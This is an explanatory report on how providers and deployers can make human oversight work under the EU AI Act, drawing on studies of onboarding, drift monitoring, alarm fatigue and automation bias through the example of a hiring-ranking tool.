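Article 9(3) gives the vendor some protection by limiting its risk management to risks it can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. But design can also improve the vendor's information about how the tool is used. The tool could summarise how often recruiters change a ranking and how long they keep applications open, without naming any recruiter or applicant. The vendor could ask the chain to return that summary every quarter and explain in the instructions which results should prompt a call. AESIA also expects the provider's work to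 continue after the system enters use.

Some instructions require more attention than anyone can give. Suppose a vendor advertises a tool that can process 500 applications an hour, but its manual requires the recruiter to check every score against the full application. At that rate, she would have 7.2 seconds for each one. Such an instruction mainly helps the vendor, because if something goes wrong, the vendor can blame her for not following it.

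The vendor shouldn't be able to rely on that instruction as an oversight measure. Article 14(3)(b) covers only measures that are "appropriate" for the deployer to implement, and an impossible task is not appropriate. The ISO draft similarly requires operating procedures to match the expected ability of the people who use the machine. The instruction is still a problem for the chain, because Article 26 obliges it to follow the manual. Before buying the tool, the chain should ask how many applications one recruiter can properly check in an hour and whether the vendor has tested this.

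### Who carries the blame?

Some commentators fear that the Act moves responsibility downstream to the people with the least control over the technology. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns of "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Our recruiter would be one if the chain disciplined her for approving 3,000 applications she never had time to read.

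The post favours Green's proposal to move from human oversight to institutional oversight. An institution would have to justify and evaluate its use of an AI system, and that use would go through democratic review and approval. Democratic review suits a public authority better than a supermarket, but requiring a justification would suit both. Before a recruiter had to oversee the tool alone, the supermarket chain would have to explain why it believes one recruiter can do so.

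Articles 14 and 26 partly address the fear about blame, because they place their duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the individual overseer. But an employer can still blame the overseer internally, and the two companies can still blame each other. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner who helps deployers prepare for the Act says many of them dismiss their own duties as "the vendor's job". This is one practitioner's experience, not a survey, but it suggests that deployers can also push responsibility onto providers.

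The best reply to the critics is that only the deployer can perform some duties. The vendor can't hire a second recruiter for the chain, extend its deadlines or promise the current recruiter that she may reject a ranking without harming her career. This justifies leaving staffing and authority to the chain, but not expecting it to compensate for a confusing screen or a missing override.

Recital 73 makes this boundary less clear. In the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the measures that the provider identifies should, where appropriate, guarantee that overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority. VDE likewise tells providers to ensure that overseers have proper skills and authority. A provider can support competence, for instance by locking the tool until a recruiter has passed a test, but it can't give her authority over a manager who wants the list approved by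 five o'clock.

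## How can an overseer learn what a system can and cannot do?

To understand the ranking tool's capacities and limitations, as Article 14(4)(a) requires, the recruiter has to know which scores to double-check. Under the Act, this information comes mainly from the instructions for use.

### What the instructions must contain

The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists the minimum contents. Five of them directly concern what a system can and can't do. The entries on the right are invented.

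| What the instructions must state | What the vendor might write |
|---|---|
| The intended purpose | Ranks written applications for warehouse and shop jobs, but not for promotions |
| The accuracy that the vendor has tested and deployers can expect, with the metrics and any known or foreseeable circumstances that affect it | Agreed with a panel of recruiters on 94% of test applications, but less often on very short ones |
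| Known or foreseeable circumstances in which proper use or foreseeable misuse may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Rejecting everyone below a fixed score can exclude qualified people with career breaks |
| When appropriate, performance for particular people or groups | 96% for domestic diplomas, 76% for foreign ones |
| When appropriate, specifications for the input data | Typed text in German or English, no scans |

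The instructions must also cover the oversight measures, logs, maintenance, help with interpreting the output, and any changes to the system that the provider planned before the first conformity assessment.

Article 13(2) requires all this to be both concise and complete, which is difficult. *Recital 72* on artificialintelligenceact.eu suggests illustrative examples, including examples of limitations. A recruiter would learn more from a pair of otherwise identical applications, one with a Polish diploma and a score 17 points lower, than from a warning that "performance may vary".

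The words "when appropriate" give a vendor some room to leave out the breakdown by group, but that would be hard to justify in hiring, where discrimination is an obvious risk. The vendor may not already have the figures, though. For the doctoral thesis *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) used hiring data to test eight products that automate the building of machine-learning models. Very few had dashboards that compared results across demographic groups. A vendor that built its ranking tool with a product lacking this feature would have to work out the breakdown itself.

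### Why a document for the deployer is not enough

The instructions for use required by Article 13 are meant for the deployer, whereas Article 14(4) is about the person who oversees the system. In a supermarket chain, the purchasing department may receive the instructions and never pass them on to that person.

McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose organisations use AI in their core business. Ten described departments that worked in isolation, and ten complained that they had to trust blindly in other companies' compliance. The researchers found their interviewees through their own professional networks and asked about AI governance in general, so the numbers don't show how often manuals fail to reach the people who need them. Still, the findings make it unwise for a vendor to assume that a PDF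 sent to head office will reach the recruiter.

A recruiter who has read the instructions still has to remember the relevant line months later, while reviewing an application with 200 more waiting. She will most easily remember the overall accuracy figure, which may be the least useful information for that decision.

Suppose the tool recommends inviting or rejecting each of 1,000 applicants, and a panel of experienced recruiters then judges the same applications. The tool agrees with the panel on 940 of them, or 94%. Of the 1,000 applicants, 900 have domestic diplomas and 100 have foreign ones:

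- Domestic diplomas: 864 right and 36 wrong (96% accuracy).
- Foreign diplomas: 76 right and 24 wrong (76% accuracy).

The error rate is one in 25 for applications with domestic diplomas and almost one in four for those with foreign ones, but a recruiter who knows only the overall figure would expect about one in 17 in both groups. If she has time to recheck 100 applications, a random selection would contain about six mistakes, but those with foreign diplomas contain 24. To choose those applications, she needs to know the error rate for each group and see on the screen which group each application belongs to.

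### Choosing what goes on a fact sheet

A model card is a short, structured description of a model's purpose, test results and known weaknesses. Developers usually write model cards for other technical people. A recruiter would benefit more from a one-page fact sheet about the finished tool, with a few patterns she can recognise in an application. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes similar "behavior descriptions", in which developers tell end users how the AI performs on particular subgroups of cases.

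The vendor then has to decide which weaknesses to include. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures for this. Coverage is the share of the system's errors that fall within a group. The error ratio is the number of wrong outputs in the group divided by the number of right ones. In our example, the foreign diplomas have a coverage of 24/60, or 40%, and an error ratio of 24/76, or about 0.32.

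A useful warning needs reasonably high values on both measures. "Applications for manual jobs" might cover nearly all the errors, but most of the scores in that group would be right, so the recruiter couldn't do much with the warning. Stringham and colleagues treated a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, which means the model was wrong at least one time in three. Our foreign-diploma pattern would miss that cut-off. But Stringham and colleagues also point out that an error ratio of 0.33 may deserve attention when the stakes are high, as they probably are when an applicant could be wrongly rejected for a job.

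An accuracy figure alone on the fact sheet may not influence people for long. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) cites an experiment in which a model's stated accuracy affected people's trust, but the effect faded quickly once they had seen the model at work. This can be harmful because people don't reliably learn what a model can and cannot do from experience with it.

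### Can overseers learn from experience?

An overseer can learn what a system can and cannot do if its mistakes follow a simple rule and somebody tells the overseer each time whether it was right. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* with a game in which online workers inspected objects on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin recommended a verdict on each object. Players could accept it, earning 4 cents if Marvin was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or have the correct answer computed and earn nothing. Players could not learn to judge the objects on their own, so they could earn money only by working out Marvin's "error boundary", the line between the cases it got right and those it got wrong.

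The researchers hired 25 workers for each version of the game and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. Players gradually learned when to overrule Marvin. One player first thought it failed only on small red circles, and took about 45 rounds to realise that it failed on small circles of any colour. Scores were lower when the rule for Marvin's errors had two parts ("red squares or small circles"), and generally fell when the objects had more visible features.

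Irregular errors caused the most trouble. In one version, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and on 15% of the others. About half the players made the best choice, and that share hardly improved with practice.

Our ranking tool would be harder still to learn, because its error rates, 24% and 4%, are much closer together. The recruiter also gets far less feedback than the players did. If she follows a bad recommendation and rejects someone, she never finds out that he would have been good at the job. Months of experience could leave her more confident without making her any better at spotting mistakes. The vendor therefore has to tell her the pattern of errors, or let her practise on cases where the right answer is already known.

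### Onboarding with examples and feedback

In a 2021 experiment, Mozannar and colleagues tried the second approach with 150 online workers, split into three groups of 50. The workers had to answer questions about short passages from Wikipedia. For each question, they could write their own answer or press a button to let an AI answer. The researchers had built the AI to be always right on some topics and always wrong on others.

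One group worked through nine teaching examples. For each one, they answered the question and then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. They also saw two contrasting examples that marked the limits of the lesson, and wrote themselves a rule about when to use the AI. Then they answered 15 questions without feedback. Another group skipped the teaching but had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

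Overall, the two groups scored about the same, 58.2 and 57.6 on a 100-point scale for how closely an answer matches the correct one. The taught group scored higher on questions they answered themselves (67.6 against 57.6), but lower on questions they handed to the AI (50.7 against 57.8). Teaching seems to have helped them recognise questions they could handle, but not questions the AI would get wrong.

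Only 25 of the 50 people in the taught group wrote down the right lessons. Others wrote rules that were too broad, for example that the AI was good at "people" when it was good at musicians, or rules that had nothing to do with its errors. Those with the right lessons scored about nine points higher than the rest, though part of the gap may reflect who was paying attention. Even the people who wrote the right lessons often failed to follow them.

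A vendor could reasonably conclude that it should state the lesson outright rather than count on recruiters to discover it. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated this step in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their software searched for regions of the data where people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each region in words. People then learned these descriptions as rules during onboarding. People working with the AI to spot traffic lights in blurry road images were 5.2% more accurate with onboarding than without it, but onboarding made no difference on multiple-choice exam questions.

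Stringham and colleagues investigated why the teaching had failed on the exam questions. They sorted the questions by subject and ruled out the possibility that the language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, had no pattern of errors worth teaching. In the health questions, for example, two subjects passed the researchers' cut-off and accounted for 36.7% of the errors. It looked more likely that the software hadn't found the patterns. When they tested four automated methods on failures they already knew about, the results were mixed, and the method from the 2023 study fell far short of finding them all.

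Stringham and colleagues also questioned how the earlier study had measured success, because someone may correctly see that the AI is likely to get a question wrong and still not know the answer. When they measured whether people could predict the AI's failures, teaching helped, even though it had not improved the accuracy of people and AI together.

A correct prediction, though, does little for an applicant unless the decision also improves. If the recruiter learns to distrust the score of a candidate with a Polish logistics diploma but can't tell what the diploma is worth, she may still reject him. The onboarding should therefore also teach her what to do when she distrusts a score, such as looking up the diploma in a recognition database or asking a colleague who knows the qualification.

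None of these experiments involved recruiters, and online workers doing unfamiliar tasks are a poor substitute. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the field, warns that unrealistic tasks and participants without expertise may distort such studies' findings about reliance. The results justify trying onboarding with examples and feedback, but a vendor would need to test its own version on working recruiters before claiming that recruiters learn from it.

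### Warnings about unsuitable inputs

An on-screen warning can point out a pattern when it matters, so the recruiter doesn't have to remember it from onboarding. The vendor can start with the input specifications in the instructions. If the tool has been tested only on typed German and English text, it can check the language and format of each application and withhold the score of a Portuguese one. Detecting less obvious departures requires a statistical comparison with the test data, and the vendor has to decide how unusual an application must be to trigger the warning.

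Such a check wouldn't catch every weakness. An application with a foreign diploma may meet every input specification and still belong to the group for which the tool is 76% accurate. The vendor needs a separate label for this group, such as "The tool is often wrong about diplomas from this country. Read the full application." The wording matters because a recruiter in a hurry could take "low reliability" as a comment on the applicant.

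Labels alone may not be enough. In the exam-question task, Mozannar and colleagues showed some people on-screen recommendations about when to use the AI, without onboarding, and those people performed worse. The software that produced the recommendations may have described the AI's failures badly, so a label based on solid test results could do better. Still, a vendor should check that its labels help before it ships them.

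### When an update changes the errors

What the recruiter has learned applies to one version of the tool. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a system that predicts which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year she knows she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor may now make worse decisions with the more accurate system, because she still trusts it on those patients.

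The researchers tested this in the assembly-line game by raising Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. People did better after the update if it introduced no new kinds of error. If it did, they did worse than they would have with the old version, because they had to learn Marvin's weaknesses again.

Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose our vendor tests both versions on 10,000 applications. The old one is right on 9,400. The new one corrects 500 of the old mistakes but makes 300 new ones, so it is right on 9,600. Its compatibility score is 9,100/9,400, or about 97%. Even with this high score, 300 of its 400 mistakes are on applications that the old version handled correctly, where the recruiter may have learned to trust the tool.

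The scores can be far lower. In simulated updates to models that predicted reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, they ranged from 40% to 76%. The simulation exaggerated the change by training the old models on 200 examples and the new ones on 5,000, but every new model was more accurate by the usual measure.

A vendor can reduce the problem during training by adding an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right. The penalised loss is L + λD, where L is the ordinary measure of error, D measures the new errors and λ sets their weight. In the simulations, developers could often make an update noticeably more compatible with little loss of accuracy, although insisting on high compatibility could make the new model less accurate. Vendors of hiring tools also have a fairness reason not to set λ too high. If the old version treated a group of applicants unfairly,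 the vendor should fix that even if recruiters have to relearn some of how the tool behaves.

Before the new version goes live, the vendor should send recruiters a short notice directly, describing any new errors that remain, with two or three examples. The vendor should also replace the affected practice cases and labels, and let the chain postpone the update until its recruiters have seen the new ones. Article 13(3) requires the instructions to cover pre-planned changes and software updates, but it does not expressly require a list of new errors. Article 13(2) does require the information to be correct, though, so a vendor could hardly leave last year's breakdown by group in the manual after an update had changed it.

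### Failures that nobody has found

No fact sheet or course can cover a failure that the provider doesn't know about. In the 2021 experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, a few test questions came from topics that the teaching examples had left out. On those questions, there was no sign that the taught group did better overall than the untaught group (70.9 points against 72.9, each with a margin of error of more than ten points).

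A system's weaknesses are harder to learn when the system is good. The researchers first considered using a leading question-answering model, but they found only a few small regions of error in it, so they built an artificial one with clearer faults. Stringham and colleagues found something similar with school mathematics problems. Five kinds of problem passed their cut-off for GPT-3.5-turbo and together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. Only one kind passed for the stronger GPT-4o, and it accounted for 11.2% of that model's errors. An overseer who had learned that one pattern would have had no warning of the other 88.8%.

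Accuracy is also hard to measure for small groups. If the vendor tested the tool on only 50 applicants with foreign diplomas and it judged 38 of them correctly, its measured accuracy would be 76%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from the low 60s to the high 80s. The fact sheet should give the number of cases along with the percentage. It should also name the groups that the vendor hasn't tested, because a recruiter who sees no warning about night-shift applicants will probably assume that the tool handles them well.

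## How does an overseer notice that a system is going wrong?

While the tool is in use, somebody has to notice the failures that its fact sheet doesn't mention. The second half of Article 14(4)(a) covers monitoring for these "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", but the Act doesn't define those words. Designers will find it more useful to ask where a failure leaves traces, since that determines who can see it.

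When the tool gets a single output wrong, such as by giving an experienced forklift driver 31 points, all the evidence is in one application. A recruiter who knows the job can spot the error without technical help, though she may well miss it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

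Drift is a change that shows only across many outputs, and hardly anyone can see it unaided. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a tool that selects 30% of female candidates and 40% of male ones, which could breach a minimum rate the provider has declared. With ten women and ten men, the tool would select three women and four men, and a recruiter reviewing the candidates one by one would notice nothing odd.

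A technical fault lies in the software or data around the model. The recruiter will notice a blank screen, but may not notice if a file converter starts dropping the second page of every CV, because the tool still gives everybody a score and the scores look normal.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides oversight into layers. Real-time overseers correct individual outputs, while others study aggregate data over days or weeks and may have the system retrained. People in a further layer enforce regulations and contracts. In the paper's hospital example, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses and clinical safety officers watch for drift. Our vendor would likewise need a screen for the recruiter and a separate dashboard for whoever manages the tool at head office.

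### Four ways to detect trouble

The simplest method is the input check. Besides withholding the score of an application in an untested language, ordinary software can look for technical faults by testing whether each file opens and whether any required field is empty. If a test fails, the application goes to a person. The software can also compare totals. If 412 applications arrived overnight and the tool scored 397, somebody needs to look for the other 15.

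An out-of-distribution score measures how much a new input differs from the data the vendor knows. One common way to compute it works like this:

1. The vendor turns each application in a reference set into a list of numbers, such as the values the model computes internally from the text.
2. For each new application, the software measures the distance to the most similar ones in that set.
3. The vendor sets a limit that 99% of ordinary applications stay under.
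4. The tool flags anything beyond the limit.

Even when nothing is wrong, this limit would flag about ten in every 1,000 ordinary applications. A bigger problem is that unusual inputs don't always lead to wrong outputs. The tool may judge a former circus rigger correctly although nobody like him has applied before, and misjudge a cashier whose application looks like hundreds of others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that people who intervene only in exceptional cases need a signal that distinguishes bad actions from unusual ones.

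Drift statistics compare recent data with a reference period. In the vendor's tests, 90% of applicants had domestic diplomas and 10% had foreign ones. Suppose the shares this month are 75% and 25%. A widely used measure, the population stability index, adds up (p − q) × ln(p/q) for all categories, where q is a category's old share and p its new one. Here the result is about 0.16, and by a rule of thumb from credit scoring, anything above 0.1 is worth investigating. An investigation would be justified even though the tool hasn't changed. If its accuracy is 96% for domestic diplomas and 76% for foreign ones, the new mix of applicants would have lowered its overall accuracy from 94% to 91%.

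The vendor can track the outputs with a control chart, a method from factory quality control. Suppose the hiring tool normally recommends interviews for 40% of applicants with foreign diplomas. In a batch of 100, chance alone would rarely move that share by more than three standard deviations, which is 3 × √(0.4 × 0.6/100), or about 15 percentage points. If the share fell to 22%, the chart would trigger an alarm. In a batch of ten, the margin is about 46 points, so there would be no alarm even if the tool recommended nobody. For small groups, the vendor has to pool several weeks of data, which delays any warning.

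Some monitors assess individual outputs. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) describes a fairness monitor that runs alongside a system and alerts users when an output needs checking. The paper suggests that the monitor could improve oversight but does not measure whether it does.

Comparing scores with later outcomes is the most direct test of whether the tool was right. The chain stores each score, waits until it knows how the person did in the job, and calculates the error rate for each group. It can then compare the results with the accuracy stated in the instructions. For hiring, this may take a year, and the chain never learns how rejected applicants would have done. It can partly fill that gap by asking experienced recruiters to judge a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the scores. The scores can also distort the outcomes, for example if a manager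 rates a new employee's work more generously because of her score of 90.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A hit is an error that an alarm flags, a miss is an error that it doesn't flag, and a false alarm is a good output that it flags.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. The vendor's alarm catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the good outputs.

| | Wrong outputs | Good outputs | Total |
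|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 hits | 49 false alarms | 65 |
| No alarm | 4 misses | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only about one alarm in four is real, because good outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1 and flagging even a small percentage of the good ones produces many false alarms. The share of real alarms falls further as the tool improves. If only ten outputs in 1,000 were wrong and the alarm worked as before, about one alarm in seven would be real.

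The alarm is still useful because the 65 flagged applications contain 16 errors, whereas 65 chosen at random would contain one or two. Checking the 49 false alarms takes the recruiter about two and a half hours, at three minutes each.

Signal detection theory separates two properties of an alarm. Sensitivity is how well it distinguishes wrong outputs from good ones. The criterion is how much evidence it needs before it goes off. If a vendor lowers the criterion, the alarm misses fewer wrong outputs but raises more false alarms. Only better sensitivity can reduce both kinds of error. The right criterion depends on how much harm each kind does. In hiring, a false alarm takes a few minutes of a recruiter's time, while a miss may deprive someone of a job.

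### Why people stop noticing

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of people watching for brief, occasional signals. He found that people detected clearly fewer signals after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes also helped considerably. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since 1948.

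The decline in vigilance typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it occurs in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% during half an hour of a monotonous task.

Psychologists still disagree about what causes the decline. People may become less able to tell signals from everything else, more reluctant to report them, or simply inattentive for a while. In September 2026, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek called the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology and its explanation an open question, in *Advances in vigilance research*. The cause matters for design because a "not sure" button might help a reluctant recruiter but not an inattentive one. A vendor could offer both the button and regular breaks.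 It shouldn't treat half an hour as a fixed limit, though, because reading applications at one's own pace is quite different from watching a clock hand.

People also miss more errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%. Something similar seems to happen with reliable AI. A user in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

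*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to see them did not consistently decline. Expertise made no reliable difference. The average effect was large, but small studies tended to report the biggest effects, which may be a sign of publication bias. In most of the studies, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of cases, a range that includes our 20 errors in 1,000.

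The shift was greater when people learned after every case whether they had been right. Almost all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which probably strengthens their expectation of finding nothing. A vendor should therefore be careful with a screen that congratulates the recruiter each time she correctly approves a score.

Planting known errors is one of the few remedies that have worked. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, though they also increased false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary trials. Students found more of the ordinary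 targets when the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, either as a block with frequent targets or as known targets scattered through the task. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

Further experiments suggested that the planted targets helped by making targets seem more common, not through the feedback alone. They also helped mainly with targets that resembled them. Many countries require airports to use this approach, with software that projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, however, inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

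The vendor could put deliberately wrong scores into the recruiter's daily queue, as AESIA's practice mode does in a test environment. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls such planted errors "canaries" and treats missed ones as direct evidence that a person's judgement has deteriorated. The vendor would have to attach the wrong scores to invented applications, so that no real applicant got one, and vary the errors, or recruiters might learn to catch only one kind of mistake.

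### Alarm fatigue and the Epic sepsis model

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alarms after getting too many of them, especially false ones. If our recruiter opened only half of the 65 alarms, she would find about eight of the 20 errors instead of 16.

Hospitals have long experience of this trade-off. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital software, released a model that predicts sepsis from patient records, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Outside researchers then compared its scores with what happened to patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that their results for the AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it,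 so random scores would achieve 0.5. One possible reason for the poor results is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor, although a doctor who prescribes them usually suspects an infection already.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, with sepsis occurring in about 3% of visits. The new version performed better than the old one at all four, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. But at a setting that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the visits it flagged involved sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would develop within 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight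 hours reduced their number but did not make them more accurate. This many alerts could cause alarm fatigue, but the study did not measure how staff reacted to them.

The score at which the model caught 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another. With a single threshold for all customers, some hospitals would get far too many alerts and others would miss most of their cases. A hiring vendor should expect similar differences between a supermarket chain and a bank, and should let each customer test the alarm on its own applicants.

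Input checks also had a drawback, because they meant waiting for a usable score. Epic advises hospitals not to use scores from the first hour if there is no blood count, because those scores vary too much. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis before the model could give them a reliable score.

Even the comparison with outcomes was imperfect, because Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert could prompt those orders and therefore appear correct, while a patient with sepsis whom nobody treated would not count as a missed case. The researchers were somewhat reassured that the overall sepsis rate had not changed since the new version arrived.

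By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still had the old one. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of the company's prediction tools performed worse and less consistently in outside studies than in Epic's own figures. A nurse could not have discovered this from the alerts on her ward. Our vendor should therefore let customers export scores in a form they can match with outcomes.

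### What overseers want on the screen

For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues held workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists who had experience of grading. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking everything themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they found slow and frustrating. They then considered checking only some of the material, such as answers with zero or full marks, or students who had narrowly failed. Some preferred to check whatever was easiest or most fun.

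The participants worked in four groups to sketch the interface they would have liked. All the groups wanted ways to sort or group the answers, and three wanted to see how confident the AI was. Two left out an "accept" button for each test because it would tempt people to mark everything again. One of these two also separated finding errors from correcting them and added reminders to take a break. Both groups of computer scientists added reminders to finish after a certain time.

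Some evidence supports using an AI's low confidence to flag likely errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers passed 122 questions to people because the AI's confidence was low, and the AI was wrong on 76 of them. But seeing the AI's two most likely answers gave people no significant help on those 76, so flagging an error doesn't guarantee that people will correct it.

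Leaving out the "accept" button would conflict with AESIA's general recommendation that a person approve every action in high-risk uses. Our vendor could require approval for each rejection, because mistakes there do the most harm, and let the recruiter check the rest of the ranking selectively.

The workshops produced opinions and paper sketches, so they can't show which design helps people catch more errors. Users' preferences are an unreliable guide to which design does. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that set out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

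### Watching, alerts or samples?

The draft European standard's three categories of oversight measure suit different failures.

| Measure | Failures it suits | Failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous watching | Visible faults, and errors that cause harm quickly but leave time to act | Drift, and rare errors during a long shift |
| Alert-triggered review | Technical faults, sudden shifts and errors of a kind the vendor expected | Errors that look like good outputs |
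| Sampling afterwards | Slow drift and kinds of error that nobody expected | Most rare single errors, and any harm already done |

Continuous watching makes little sense for a tool that ranks applications overnight, because it takes a lot of a person's time and depends on the kind of attention that fades fastest. It is easier to justify for a machine that could injure someone within seconds, though even there an alarm should support the person watching.

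Checking a random sample can show that the error rate has changed, but it is likely to miss individual errors when they are rare. If the recruiter checks 200 random outputs, she should find about four errors when the rate is 2% and about 12 when it has tripled to 6%, so she would probably notice the change. But if four of the 935 outputs that the alarm did not flag are wrong and she checks 100 of the 935, she has an almost two-in-three chance of finding none of the four.

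Alerts and samples therefore work better together. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect in principle, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 reached it by combining flags with ordinary review. When the AI flagged all of those errors, the numbers rose to 21 and 27. A gap remained because ordinary review can also find types of error that the AI cannot detect.

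If our recruiter has time to review 100 of every 1,000 applications, she could open all 65 that the alarm flags and 35 others chosen at random. Those 35 will usually contain no errors, but after 20,000 applications she would have checked 700 unflagged ones and found about three errors that the alarm missed. The vendor could use those errors to improve the alarm.

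## Does awareness of automation bias reduce it?

Alarms and samples can show the recruiter a suspicious score, but they don't help if she accepts it because it came from the tool. Article 14(4)(b) requires only that she can "remain aware" of this tendency, known as automation bias. Experiments suggest that people can know about the bias and still follow bad advice. The countermeasures that have some evidence behind them mostly change what people see or do, not only what they know.

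### Errors of commission and omission

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on biased advice in hiring, uses a definition by Mosier and colleagues that divides automation bias into two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. Our recruiter would make one if she rejected an experienced forklift driver because the tool gave him 31 points. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. If the tool normally warns about expired forklift licences but misses one, she may invite the applicant without checking the date.

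Most of the experiments below measure commission, probably because it is easier to study. A researcher can plant a wrong recommendation and count how many people follow it.

Recruiters also make mistakes without a tool, so counting bad decisions is not enough to measure automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes a stricter measure, proposed by Goddard and colleagues, of how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgement. Researchers therefore need to know what each person would have decided alone. They can have the same people judge the same cases with and without the advice, or record each person's answer before showing the advice.

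### Knee scans and mammograms

Wang and colleagues (2023) had 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals look for a torn ligament in 200 knee MRI scans. Each clinician read the scans twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI's diagnosis on screen and once without. The order of the two rounds was random.

The AI raised average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. In 833 of the 8,000 pairs of readings, correct advice put a clinician right, but in 132, a clinician was right alone but wrong with wrong advice. Those 132 made up 45.5% of all the mistakes clinicians made with the AI. Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance firm, describes this in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* as point (b) failing "in exactly the way the provision anticipates and cannot prevent".

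When clinicians in the study had read a scan correctly alone, they got it wrong with the AI less than one time in 200 if the AI was right, but almost one time in four if the AI was wrong. Wrong advice evidently did harm, but perhaps less than the 45.5% suggests. The scans that the AI misread may have been hard for people too, and people are inconsistent on hard scans. When the AI and the unaided clinician were both wrong, the clinician went against the AI's advice and got the scan right in the AI round more than a third of the time. Some of the 132 reversals would therefore probably have happened without any AI.

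An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, found much larger effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

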